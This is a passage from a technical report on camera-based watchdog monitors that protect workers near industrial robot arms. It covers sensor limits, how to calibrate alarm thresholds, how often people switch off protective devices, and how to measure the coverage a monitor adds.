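If the camera replaced the scanner in the example cell, the person and the arm would both keep moving at full speed for another 0.2 s. In that time they close

$$0.2 \times (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.52\ \text{m},$$

so the required separation distance would grow from 2.05 m to 2.57 m.

A watchdog monitor doesn't replace the scanner, so the scanner's zone can stay as it is. The extra 0.52 m matters for people the scanner misses. Suppose a hand and the arm move towards each other, with the hand moving at 1.6 m/s. Ignoring measurement uncertainty, a sensor with the scanner's reaction time must first detect the hand at least 1.10 m away to stop the arm before contact. The camera monitor must detect it at least 1.62 m away. If the hand were first detected at 1.2 m, the faster sensor would stop the arm with 0.1 m to spare, but with the camera monitor the arm would hit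 the hand at about 0.56 m/s.

The monitor therefore has to watch all the time, not only after the scanner has visibly failed. It also has to start tracking people well outside the scanner's zone, so that it already has the position of anyone who walks in. This does not help with a hand that appears from behind the rack at 1.2 m. For that case, engineers can move the camera to get an earlier view, or slow the arm near the rack. Halving the arm's speed there to 0.5 m/s reduces the distance the monitor needs to 1.0 m, which fully offsets the camera's slower reaction.

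### Accuracy per image and per approach

Developers usually test person detectors on single images, but to protect a worker, the monitor must detect each approach in time. Suppose 1,000 people approach the arm and the camera takes 20 images of each. If a detector misses 1% of the 20,000 images at random, the chance that it misses any given ten images in a row is $0.01^{10}$, or one in $10^{20}$, so in practice it detects everyone. Each missed image still delays the alarm by 0.05 s, in which the separation shrinks by 0.13 m.

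A second detector misses only 20 images, a tenth as many, but all 20 show one worker in a reflective suit, whom it never recognises. It scores better per image but does not protect that worker. If one approach in 1,000 involves a posture or clothing that the detector never recognises, it misses at least one approach in 1,000, whatever its frame rate.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the conversion from images to operations explicit, for a camera that has to detect an airfield sign while an aircraft taxis. The system confirms the sign once at least $x$ of $n$ images contain a detection, and it may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If every image had the same miss probability $p$ and the misses were independent, the probability of failing to confirm the sign would be

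$$P = \sum_{m=n-x+1}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}.$$

If the system must detect a sign in at least two of ten images, a network that misses the sign in 30% of images would miss only about 1.4 signs in 10,000 and meet the limit. But if fog hid the sign throughout one taxi operation in 1,000, the system would miss at least five times as many signs as the limit allows, however well the network performed on clear days.

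Real misses come in runs, because consecutive images are nearly identical. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) allows for this by reducing the number of test images it counts. The reduction factor is

$$L = 1 + 2\sum_{l \ge 1} \rho_l,$$

where $\rho_l$ is the correlation between failures $l$ images apart. If the correlation is 0.9 for neighbouring images and falls by a tenth with each further step, $L$ is 19, and 19,000 images tell the engineers about as much as 1,000 independent ones. (The calculation in the paper halves the number once more because of how its test recordings were sampled.)

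The same paper estimates dangerous failures per hour by multiplying the number of checks in an hour by the probability of a wrong prediction and by the probability that a wrong prediction leads to contact. It estimates the last factor by placing the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot. If a camera system acts as primary protection and makes 20 checks a second, or 72,000 an hour, the product of the two probabilities would have to be under 1.4 in 100 billion to stay below the limit for performance level d.

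For the barrierless system of 2022, Amaya-Mejía and colleagues report 97.9% accuracy for the stop zone in a video of 900 images. This figure can mislead because it also counts the correct decisions that nobody was in the zone. When a person was in the zone, the system placed them there 91.5% of the time, so it missed about one in twelve. The recording does not show whether these misses were spread over many approaches or concentrated in a few.

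Failing to detect an approaching person is more serious if the cameras can loosen the robot's protections as well as tighten them. NVIDIA describes a system in which cameras mute an autonomous forklift's onboard safety functions while the forklift is inside a trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area.

### Crouching, protective clothing and hidden workers

The broadest comparison of sensors in a factory setting is *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021). Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues recorded more than 55 hours in industrial warehouses with several sensors on a mobile platform and labelled two difficult scenes by hand. One was an open area where people pushed carts, sat and knelt. The other was a narrow storage room with one or two people who always stood upright. The table gives *average precision*, which is high when a detector finds most people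 and produces few false detections.

| Sensor and training | Open area | Storage room |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner near the floor | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| 3D lidar, trained on street scenes | 82.9% | 90.4% |
| Same lidar detector, trained on warehouse data | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Colour and depth camera | 91.1% | 99.0% |

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and this one sends them in many directions instead of a single plane. The floor-level scanner detected standing people well but did poorly in the open area, partly because carts, brooms and forklift forks blocked its beam. Only the camera methods reliably detected people in any posture, including kneeling and lying on the floor. They also detected people in unusual protective clothing if the developers had first trained them on large collections of ordinary photographs.

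These results support using a camera alongside a floor-level scanner, but they provide little evidence about the worst cases. The two scenes last three minutes in total. The team also excluded people who were so well hidden that the lidar registered fewer than seven points on them, although these are the people a watchdog monitor is meant to detect.

A more recent test by Jayawickrama and colleagues used an overhead lidar, mounted like the example camera. They retrained five detectors on only 29 labelled scans of three people, then tested them on 76 scans with ten new people. The detector that did best within 1 m of the point below the sensor found 96.6% of people there, but 72.9% over the full area, which extended to about 4.5 m. Another detector found 84.7% over the full area. A miss in this test could also mean that the detector found the person but placed them slightly wrong.

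Before retraining, two of the detectors, which came from driving research, had found nobody, so a good score from one viewpoint is weak evidence of a good score from another. The results are broken down by distance but not by posture or clothing, so they do not show whether the missed people were crouching. Four of the detectors took 32 to 46 ms per scan on a server. The fifth took 229 ms, during which a person and the example arm would move 0.6 m closer together.

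Hiding some parts of the body harms recognition more than hiding others. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that recognises what a worker is doing during assembly. Its accuracy was 77% with the worker's face hidden, 43% with the upper body hidden and 30% with the whole body hidden. Recognising an action is harder than detecting a person, so these figures don't show how often a monitor would miss someone. The model also was not trained on hidden bodies. Still, the large drop with the upper body hidden suggests that a camera may struggle to recognise a worker when it can see only an arm over a rack.

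More cameras reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues calculated that fewer than 10 cameras would give two views of nearly every joint in their furnished home if nothing blocked the view. With the furniture in place, they needed 19 for 95% coverage. Placement also mattered. Eight cameras gave three or more views of 71% of the room when spread around it, but of only 34% when pointed at the robot's work area. If every camera points at the arm, the monitor may therefore detect people only when they are already beside it.

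There are few published results from working factories. Bajrami and colleagues, from the Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing engineering, installed a depth camera in two production cells and mapped where people stood over several shifts. The map let them propose a smaller scanner zone that passers-by would enter less often. In one cell the scanner distance shrank from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. They published no detection rates, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private.

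A place hidden from the camera would look empty on such a map, so the team keep the camera out of the safety circuit. An engineer reviews each proposal, and the new zone must still satisfy the separation formula. The companies allowed the camera into their cells only on these terms, and no other companies agreed to take part.

### What each sensor misses

| Sensor | Strength | How it can miss a person |
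|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Recognises people in many postures | Darkness, glare, smoke, unfamiliar appearance; no direct distance measurement |
| Depth camera | Adds distance to the image | Missing readings at edges and on shiny surfaces; narrow field of view |
| Floor-level laser scanner | Fast and simple | Anyone above, below or behind an obstacle in its plane |
| 3D lidar | Works without light and covers a wide area | Too few points on a distant or half-hidden person; a person beside a wall can merge with it |
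| Radar | Works in darkness, fog and smoke | Coarse sideways position; individual limbs may be impossible to locate |

Radar has the most useful strengths for a cell where a camera might fail, because dust, steam and poor light hardly affect it. However, its angular resolution is poor. *What Limits mmWave Human-State Sensing for Robot Perception?* (2026) gives a beam width of about 14° for a compact sensor that fits on a robot. At 3 m, the beam is about 0.7 m wide, so the sensor has difficulty separating a hand from the body behind it. A network trained on radar data may still output a plausible skeleton, with limbs in positions that the radar never measured. If a person's position is uncertain by 0.4 m instead of 0.1 m, the required distance between the person and the robot grows by 0.3 m. Radar is therefore better at detecting whether someone is behind a rack than at measuring how close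 their fingers are to the robot.

Radar generally cannot detect people behind solid obstacles either. *mmMirror* (2025) notes that most methods rely on a direct line of sight to the person. In its example, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s and a person walking at 1 m/s both start 3 m from a blind corner and collide after 3.3 s. It proposes placing a panel at the corner to reflect the radar signal, which requires someone to know in advance where the blind spot is.

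According to the Italian technology site Macitynet, the robot maker KUKA and the software company Algorized presented a radar system at the CES trade show in 2026 that they claim detects motionless people from their breathing and heartbeat, even behind obstructions. The report mentions a SIL 2 certification, but only for the radar sensor, and gives no test results.

Combining sensors helps only if the engineers decide what the monitor does when the sensors disagree. When Linder and colleagues simply merged the detections from several sensors, they found more of the people but also got more false detections. This may be acceptable for a watchdog monitor, since an extra stop usually does less harm than a missed person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a different kind of second layer, which is meant to detect when the first detector has missed a safety-critical object,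 though it can also miss things.

### Predicting where a person will move

A monitor that predicts movement can trigger the stop earlier. In the example cell, a correct prediction 0.2 s ahead would offset the 0.52 m that the slower camera adds to the required separation.

Lee and colleagues tested a predictor that takes the last 3 s of a person's movement and generates 32 possible continuations. If any continuation brings the person within 0.2 m of a robot arm in the next 1.5 s, the arm withdraws. It resumes once the distance has stayed above 0.3 m for a second. The team replayed 130 recordings of four people against a fixed robot movement, using time shifts to produce 4,976 cases, and counted how often the moving robot entered the person's path.

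| Rule for withdrawing | Robot entered the path | Time spent withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Person now within 0.5 m, with 1 s extra delay | 31.65% | 15.18% |
| Person now within 0.5 m, no extra delay | 26.29% | 15.49% |
| Predicted to come within 0.2 m | 7.32% | 17.30% |

Prediction reduced the interference by nearly three-quarters, with slightly more time lost. Even an extra second of delay mattered less than having no prediction. However, a robot can enter someone's path without colliding with them, and the people in the recordings could not react to the robot. The predictor had also learned from four hours of recordings made in the same room. The robot entered the path in 26.57% of cases when the predictor learned from one hour of recordings, without the artificial variations the team had added to its training.

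A less accurate predictor can be safer. A retrained competing method had an average error of 0.22 m, close to the 0.20 m of the team's own predictor, but left the robot in the way in 16.46% of cases. Another method, with an error of 0.40 m, reduced this to 5.49% by keeping the arm withdrawn 27.90% of the time. Even with the team's own predictor, none of the 32 predicted movements stayed within 0.3 m of the person's actual movement in 31% of the test sequences.

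The effect of such an error depends on how the robot uses the prediction. If the monitor only uses it to stop the robot earlier, wrongly predicting that someone will approach wastes production time, and missing an approach leaves the ordinary 0.3 s reaction time. If the robot keeps moving because a person will probably walk past, an error removes protection. Suppose the monitor lets the arm run at full speed with a person 1.2 m away because they are heading for the door. If they turn and reach for a dropped part, the arm will hit their hand before it can stop.

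Huang and colleagues built a module that makes this second kind of decision. It estimates whether a person is working separately or wants to guide the arm by hand. The arm keeps its distance in the first case and yields to the person's touch in the second. They warn that people's irregular movements can cause wrong estimates and even dangerous actions, and they consider the module less ready for industry than their two simpler ones. The assembly model tested with hidden bodies has the same difficulty, because its robot starts to help after observing only 60% to 80% of the worker's motion.

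### Agility's human detection

Agility's humanoid Digit already works at sites run by Amazon, GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota, according to Quartz (2026). Agility is using NVIDIA's technology to build a detection system meant to let Digit work close to people. OODA Loop reports that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said the company has a first prototype in its laboratory and is aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027.

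In an earlier press release, Agility Robotics listed a category 1 stop, a safety controller and an emergency stop button on the robot. These stop Digit once something or someone has ordered it to stop, but they do not detect people.

The evidence for the detection system comes from the companies involved. NVIDIA says its inspection laboratory is examining Digit's safety software and AI components before an outside body certifies the robot. NVIDIA also supplies the computer, so this inspection is not independent. None of these accounts includes a detection rate, a response time or a result from an outside tester. An independent test would have to include people who kneel, stand half hidden or step out from behind a shelf, and time each halt from when the person becomes visible until the robot stops moving.

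## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the monitors described so far calculate a score that rises as a situation looks more dangerous, but a stop circuit can only be open or closed. Engineers therefore choose a threshold, and the monitor commands a stop when the score crosses it.

### Missed detections and false stops

Suppose the example monitor outputs values between 0 and 1 while the arm is moving, and a pick's score is the highest of them. Normal picks average 0.3 and picks that endanger someone average 0.6. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so they overlap.

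| Threshold | False stops per 1,000 normal picks | Missed detections per 1,000 dangerous picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 159 | 23 |
| 0.45 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.50 | 23 | 159 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 500 |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both, engineers need a monitor whose scores overlap less.

A higher threshold can also delay the alarm. If the score climbs by 0.1 with each camera image, a threshold of 0.6 triggers the stop two images later than a threshold of 0.4. By then the person and the arm are 0.26 m closer together. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore tries 100 alarm settings and plots accuracy against detection time for each. Detection time alone is a poor guide because a detector can be very fast by raising an alarm at the start of every run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out.

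### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from normal runs, with a limit on false alarms that the engineers choose in advance. It works as follows:

1. Record $n$ normal runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose the share $a$ of normal runs in which a false alarm is acceptable.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the score at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

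With 99 runs and $a = 0.05$, the rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the monitor works.

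The extra 1 in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the formula sets the threshold at the highest score, while a plain 95% quantile sets it at the second highest and allows false alarms in up to 2 of 21 runs, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses the plain quantile, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded score is high enough to support a 5% limit. Agia calibrated the Sentinel monitor on 50 runs for each simulated task but on only 10 for the real chair-pushing robot. With 10 runs, the lowest limit that a recorded score can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

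The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded. For any one set, the long-run rate will usually be between about 2% and 9%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces this dependence on chance by calculating the threshold from 32 random halves of the normal runs and averaging the results.

A false-alarm limit of 5% per run is common in research but would be far too loose for a factory. If each pick takes 10 s, an eight-hour shift has 2,880 picks, and a 5% limit would allow 144 false stops. To allow only one per shift, the engineers would have to record at least 2,879 normal picks, almost a full shift, and set the threshold at the highest score among them, which could come from a single odd pick.

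### What the limit does not cover

Conformal calibration sets no limit on missed detections, because it uses no dangerous runs. Even a monitor that produced random scores would meet the false-alarm limit. In the invented example, a 5% false-alarm limit puts the threshold at about 0.46, and the monitor misses about 9% of dangerous picks. If dangerous picks had an average score of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the threshold and the guarantee would not change, but the monitor would miss about 74% of them.

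The calibration runs also have to be safe. Developers usually calibrate on runs in which the robot completed its task, but a worker may have leaned over the rack during some of them without being hit. If this happened in five of the 99 runs and those five had the highest scores, the 95th smallest score would come from a dangerous run. Someone therefore has to check the recordings for people as well as dropped parts.

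Finally, the limit holds only if the new runs are *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. *Foundational World Models* warns that this does not strictly hold for deployed robots, because their data are correlated over time and their scores shift with lighting, operators, hardware wear and sensor drift. In the example cell, a monitor calibrated in June may stop the arm every afternoon in December, when low sun reaches the table. Changes that lower the scores, such as dirt on the lens blurring people's outlines, are worse because nobody notices them.

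A threshold may become unreliable when the task or policy changes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that successful runs had similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so its thresholds seemed to transfer. But when Liu and colleagues applied Sentinel to a different policy, false alarms were several times as frequent as the thresholds were meant to allow. Engineers should therefore repeat the calibration after any change to the policy, the camera or the parts.

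### Calibrating on dangerous runs

According to Agia, a guarantee of detecting failures would require data from failed runs as well as successful ones. Engineers would reverse the calculation above by recording 99 dangerous runs, sorting their scores and choosing the 5th smallest as the threshold. A new dangerous run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it.

A late alarm counts as a missed detection, so the engineers should use only the score the monitor had reached while a stop could still prevent harm. For a hand moving towards the example arm at full speed, this is the score reached while the hand was at least 1.62 m away.

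The two calibrations may require incompatible thresholds. In the invented example, the threshold must be at least 0.46 to limit false stops to 5%, but at most 0.44 to limit missed detections to 5%. The engineers therefore have to exceed 5% on one kind of error or improve the monitor.

Dangerous runs are hard to obtain. Engineers can't ask workers to put their hands in front of a moving gripper, so they would have to use dummies or simulations. The limit then applies only to dangers like the staged ones, but a watchdog monitor is also meant to catch dangers that nobody thought to stage. Calibrating on dangerous runs is still worthwhile, because a monitor that misses many staged approaches is unlikely to do better with real ones.

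### Thresholds that change during a run

A score may vary during a normal run, such as being low while the arm crosses empty space and higher while the gripper closes on a part. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal value, so it is too lenient for the rest of the run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative.

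Many developers therefore let the threshold vary with time, as in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which introduced the FAIL-Detect comparison, and in *SAFE*. *Foresight* (2026) gives the calculation in full. It first finds the average score $\mu_t$ of the normal runs at each time $t$ and a measure $\sigma_t$ of how much the scores vary around it. For each run $i$, it then finds the largest deviation from the average:

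$$R_i = \sup_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The value $\hat q$ is the $(1-a)$ quantile of these deviations, and the threshold is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t.$$

Suppose $\hat q$ is 3. While the arm crosses empty space, the average score is 0.1 and the variation is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.16. While the gripper closes, the average is 0.4 and the variation is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.70. A score of 0.5 therefore triggers an alarm in empty space but not during the grip. Because each run contributes only its largest deviation, the false-alarm limit still applies to the whole run rather than to each moment.

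This method's weakness is that it relies on elapsed time. If the policy pauses for two seconds before reaching for a part, the threshold for the grip takes effect two seconds too early, and the low threshold that follows may cause a false stop. Varying the threshold also does little for a monitor that detects people, since a worker can lean over the rack at any point in a pick.

Engineers have to measure how often a monitor falsely stops the robot, because they cannot read that rate off the chosen setting. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, the setting $a$ is the nominal limit on the share of runs with a false alarm. The method that compares objects' paths worked best with $a$ between 0.05 and 0.15, but the neural network became competitive only between 0.85 and 0.99, which nominally allows false alarms in almost every run. The monitor flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal moments at 0.05 and 10% to 15% at 0.99.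 These are percentages of moments, not runs, so they do not show whether the limit held.

### False stops in an eight-hour shift

A monitor that judges each image separately has many chances to make a mistake. At 20 images a second, the example camera takes 576,000 images in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 images of a safe scene, it raises about 58 false alarms per shift, or one every eight minutes.

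Real dangers are much rarer. If a worker leans towards the moving gripper once in 20 shifts, there are about 1,150 false alarms for each real one, even if the monitor never misses anyone. Workers who see only false alarms will probably stop taking them seriously.

Requiring three flagged images in a row before raising the alarm prevents isolated errors from triggering it. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 1.7 million shifts. But errors often persist. A reflection that lasts half a second appears in ten images, so it would still cause a false alarm.

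Waiting for a third image instead of acting on the first adds 0.1 s, in which the person and the arm come 0.26 m closer. The example monitor's 0.3 s reaction time already includes a second image, so a third would add 0.05 s and 0.13 m. The delay is longer for people who are hard to see. If the monitor recognises a half-hidden worker in only half of the images, at random, it needs 2 images on average for one detection but 14 for three in a row. The extra 12 images take 0.6 s, in which the person and the arm come 1.56 m closer. Accepting any three detections among five images shortens the wait, because one missed image no longer restarts the count.

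### Why people switch off protective devices

If a worker needs half a minute to check the cell and restart the arm, 58 false stops take up 29 minutes of the shift. The worker then has a good reason to disable the monitor.

Safety engineers call this *defeating* a protective device, and it is common. For Germany's accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from safety specialists (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). Respondents estimated that people had defeated almost 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. Of the reasons they gave, 43% were faster work, time pressure or higher output.

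The team also examined about 200 cases of defeated devices in factories. Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average, less than half the time that the 58 false stops would take up in one shift. People often defeated a device for a particular job, but in more than two-thirds of such cases they left it disabled when the machine returned to automatic operation. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2.

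A newer survey suggests that the problem persists. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of all machines, 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. This doesn't demonstrate an improvement, because the older survey counted devices rather than machines. Both surveys rely on estimates, and the newer one recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media.

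In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents said people had defeated safeguards with a superior's knowledge. Where managers tolerated the practice, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

Neither survey measured how often false stops led people to defeat safety devices, so the connection is inferred from complaints about lost time. Some evidence also points against a strong effect. In the newer survey, only 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that devices like light barriers get in the way less. A camera monitor would presumably share this advantage, but only if it rarely stopped the robot without cause.

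People sometimes defeat safeguards for reasons unrelated to thresholds. Troubleshooting was the most frequently named occasion, at 63.3%, and KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) notes that many machines offer no safe way to troubleshoot them. A monitor in the example cell would need a slow mode that lets a technician watch the gripper up close.

The risk that workers will defeat the monitor changes which threshold is best. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 95% of dangerous situations, but the extra false stops lead workers to switch the monitor off for a tenth of the time. It then detects only 85.5%, less than the original 90%. If the monitor's switch is in the same stop circuit as the scanner's, a worker who carelessly bridges the circuit may also disable the scanner.

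### Slowing before stopping

The response is usually graded, so that a weak alarm slows the arm and a strong one stops it. Kim and colleagues' motor line did this with two zones. A monitor can also use two thresholds, or slow the arm after one flagged image and stop it after three.

In the example cell, slowing the arm removes the delay that confirmation would otherwise cause. The monitor needs 0.25 s to act on a single image. If it then orders half speed and the arm brakes as hard as it would for a stop, the arm has slowed to 0.75 m/s when the third image confirms the danger 0.1 s later. The stop command continues the braking, and the arm comes to rest 0.65 s after the first image, as it would if the monitor had ordered a stop immediately. If the monitor waited for three images without slowing the arm, stopping would take 0.75 s.

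If the second image is clear, the arm has slowed only to about 0.88 m/s and can speed up again by itself. Each isolated error delays the arm by less than a hundredth of a second, and 58 of them in a shift add up to less than half a second. This preserves the monitor's one-way authority, because the monitor lifts only its own restriction.

This works only if the robot can slow down as quickly as it can stop, without dropping or swinging its load. Monitors that watch the policy may also score the slower motion as unfamiliar, and any threshold that depends on elapsed time will no longer match the robot's progress through the task. If glare keeps the score high all afternoon, the arm runs at half speed the whole time, which gives workers almost as much reason to disable the monitor as repeated stops would.

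Neither survey tested whether graded responses make people less likely to defeat safeguards. When DGUV asked what would help, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machines, but most respondents were safety professionals, not the operators who would work with these safeguards.

Engineers also have to resist raising the threshold after every complaint. Everyone in the cell notices a false stop, but a missed detection goes unnoticed if the worker happens to pull their hand away in time, so adjusting the threshold in response to complaints alone steadily raises it. Before each increase, the engineers can replay the recorded dangerous runs and count how many the monitor would miss at the new threshold.

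## Measuring how much a monitor adds

A watchdog monitor adds protection only in critical situations that the primary safety system has missed. Engineers therefore have to measure its *coverage* on those situations alone. Coverage is the share of them that the monitor detects in time to prevent harm. The number of recorded dangerous runs the monitor misses is a poor measure of its benefit if the primary system, such as a scanner, would have stopped the robot arm in most of those runs anyway.

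### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose 1,000 critical situations arise in cells like the example cell. In 990 of them, someone walks into the scanner's zone and the scanner stops the arm. In the other 10, someone leans over the rack. The table compares two hypothetical monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, of the 990 that the scanner also detects | 990 | 600 |
| Detected, of the 10 that the scanner misses | 0 | 8 |
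| Overall detection rate | 99.0% | 60.8% |
| Coverage | 0% | 80% |
| People still hurt | 10 | 2 |

Monitor A might be a network trained on recordings of people walking upright. It has an excellent detection rate but protects nobody. Accuracy is even less informative when the test also includes normal picks. If 99,000 are added, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

Coverage also gives the rate of harm that remains:

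$$\text{harm with the monitor} = \text{critical situations the primary misses} \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

If the scanner misses one critical situation in 20 shifts and the monitor's coverage is 80%, someone gets hurt about once in 100 shifts.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage does not account for production lost because of the monitor. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that cover both protection and lost production. The measures, developed for monitors that check a trained perception model, compare the system without the monitor, the system with it, and an ideal system whose perception is always right.

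Each situation $x_i$ in a test gets a safety score $R^S$ and a work score $R^M$, which add up everything that happens afterwards. With the subscripts 0 for no monitor, $m$ for the monitor and $*$ for the ideal system, the measures are

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R^S_m(x_i) - R^S_0(x_i)\big),$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R^S_*(x_i) - R^S_m(x_i)\big),$$

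$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R^M_0(x_i) - R^M_m(x_i)\big).$$

In the example cell, "no monitor" means the policy with its scanner. Suppose 10 of 1,000 picks would injure someone without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 8 of these injuries but falsely stops 30 of the other 990 picks. An injury scores 0 for safety and any other outcome scores 1, so the average safety score is 0.990 without the monitor, 0.998 with it and 1.000 in the ideal system. The safety gain is 0.008 and the residual hazard is 0.002. If an interrupted pick has a work score of 0, the availability cost is 0.030.

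The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard without the monitor, here 0.010. Dividing the gain by this sum gives the coverage, 80%. The same monitor would have a smaller safety gain in a safer cell because there would be less harm to prevent. Engineers can also choose scores that reflect severity, such as 0.9 for a bruise and 0 for a crushed hand.

The measured benefit of a monitor depends heavily on what is counted. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a trained pedestrian detector. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the team repeated the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one image to the next. The team scored the monitor both by the detector's errors in each image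 and by the accidents.

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability when scored by errors, but only half when scored by accidents, and in that case the car spends most of its time stopped. The "half" is a rough figure, because a gain of 0.075 over 53 runs corresponds to only about four prevented accidents. The loss of availability is high partly because each alarm is assumed to end the drive, so a single early false alarm loses all the time that follows. A factory arm that restarts after half a minute would lose much less.

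A monitor can make a system less safe. Guerin and colleagues also tested one that rechecks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. Its safety gain was 0.805 when scored on individual sites, but 0.108 when scored on where the drone finally landed. The gain fell because rejecting a safe site sometimes left no other, and the drone then came down by parachute wherever it was. In some cases the gain was negative. A monitor could also reduce safety on a robot that falls over or swings its load when it stops.

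### Unfamiliar images as a substitute for errors

Many developers test whether their monitor recognises images from outside the training data, rather than measuring errors or harm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is a poor substitute, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, and no clear boundary separates the two kinds. For example, when the team made test images moderately brighter, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and whether those images still count as familiar is subjective.

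To find the best the substitute could do, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by telling it which images were unfamiliar, then counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. In more than half of 18 tests with kinds of objects that the classifier had never learned, the detector missed over 7% of the mistakes, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when they altered the brightness or sharpness of images or manipulated them to deceive the classifier. They also compared six real monitors, and the one that caught the most mistakes did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images.

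These experiments used small pictures and no robots, but the box-closing robots described earlier showed the same pattern, often succeeding with boxes of unfamiliar size. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) agrees that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Unfamiliar conditions still belong in the test. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends including every threat identified in the hazard analysis, because a monitor may handle fog well and fail with winter clothing.

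For a watchdog monitor, the policy's errors are also only a substitute, since a policy can endanger someone without making one.

### A better controller can lower coverage

Engineers could measure the monitor's coverage once and, after each retraining of the policy, measure only how often the new version creates critical situations. Estimating the remaining harm from these two numbers with the formula would take far less testing than waiting for accidents.

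Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this shortcut can fail. They simulated a car controlled by a neural network and saved five versions of the network during training. The monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked objects with a lidar, estimated their speed relative to the car and braked when an object came within the braking distance.

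Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 trips in four traffic settings, with four random variations per setting. The base setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, and the other settings doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team recorded its actions and then replayed the same drive with the monitor, logging alarms but not letting the monitor brake until 2 s before the known crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm would have slowed the car and might have prevented the crash they wanted to test.

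The first three rows of results are for the base setting.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, average of all four settings | 0.256 | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.174 |

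Between stages 2 and 5, crashes by the controller alone fell 42% in the base setting. But the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 24% to 43%, which cancelled out the improvement. Averaged over the settings, the car with its monitor crashed 13% more often at stage 5 than at stage 2. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the controller alone caused 26% fewer crashes, but the car with its monitor had 18% more. Using the coverage from stage 2 to predict the crash rate at stage 5 would have given 0.107 crashes per km instead of the measured 0.174.

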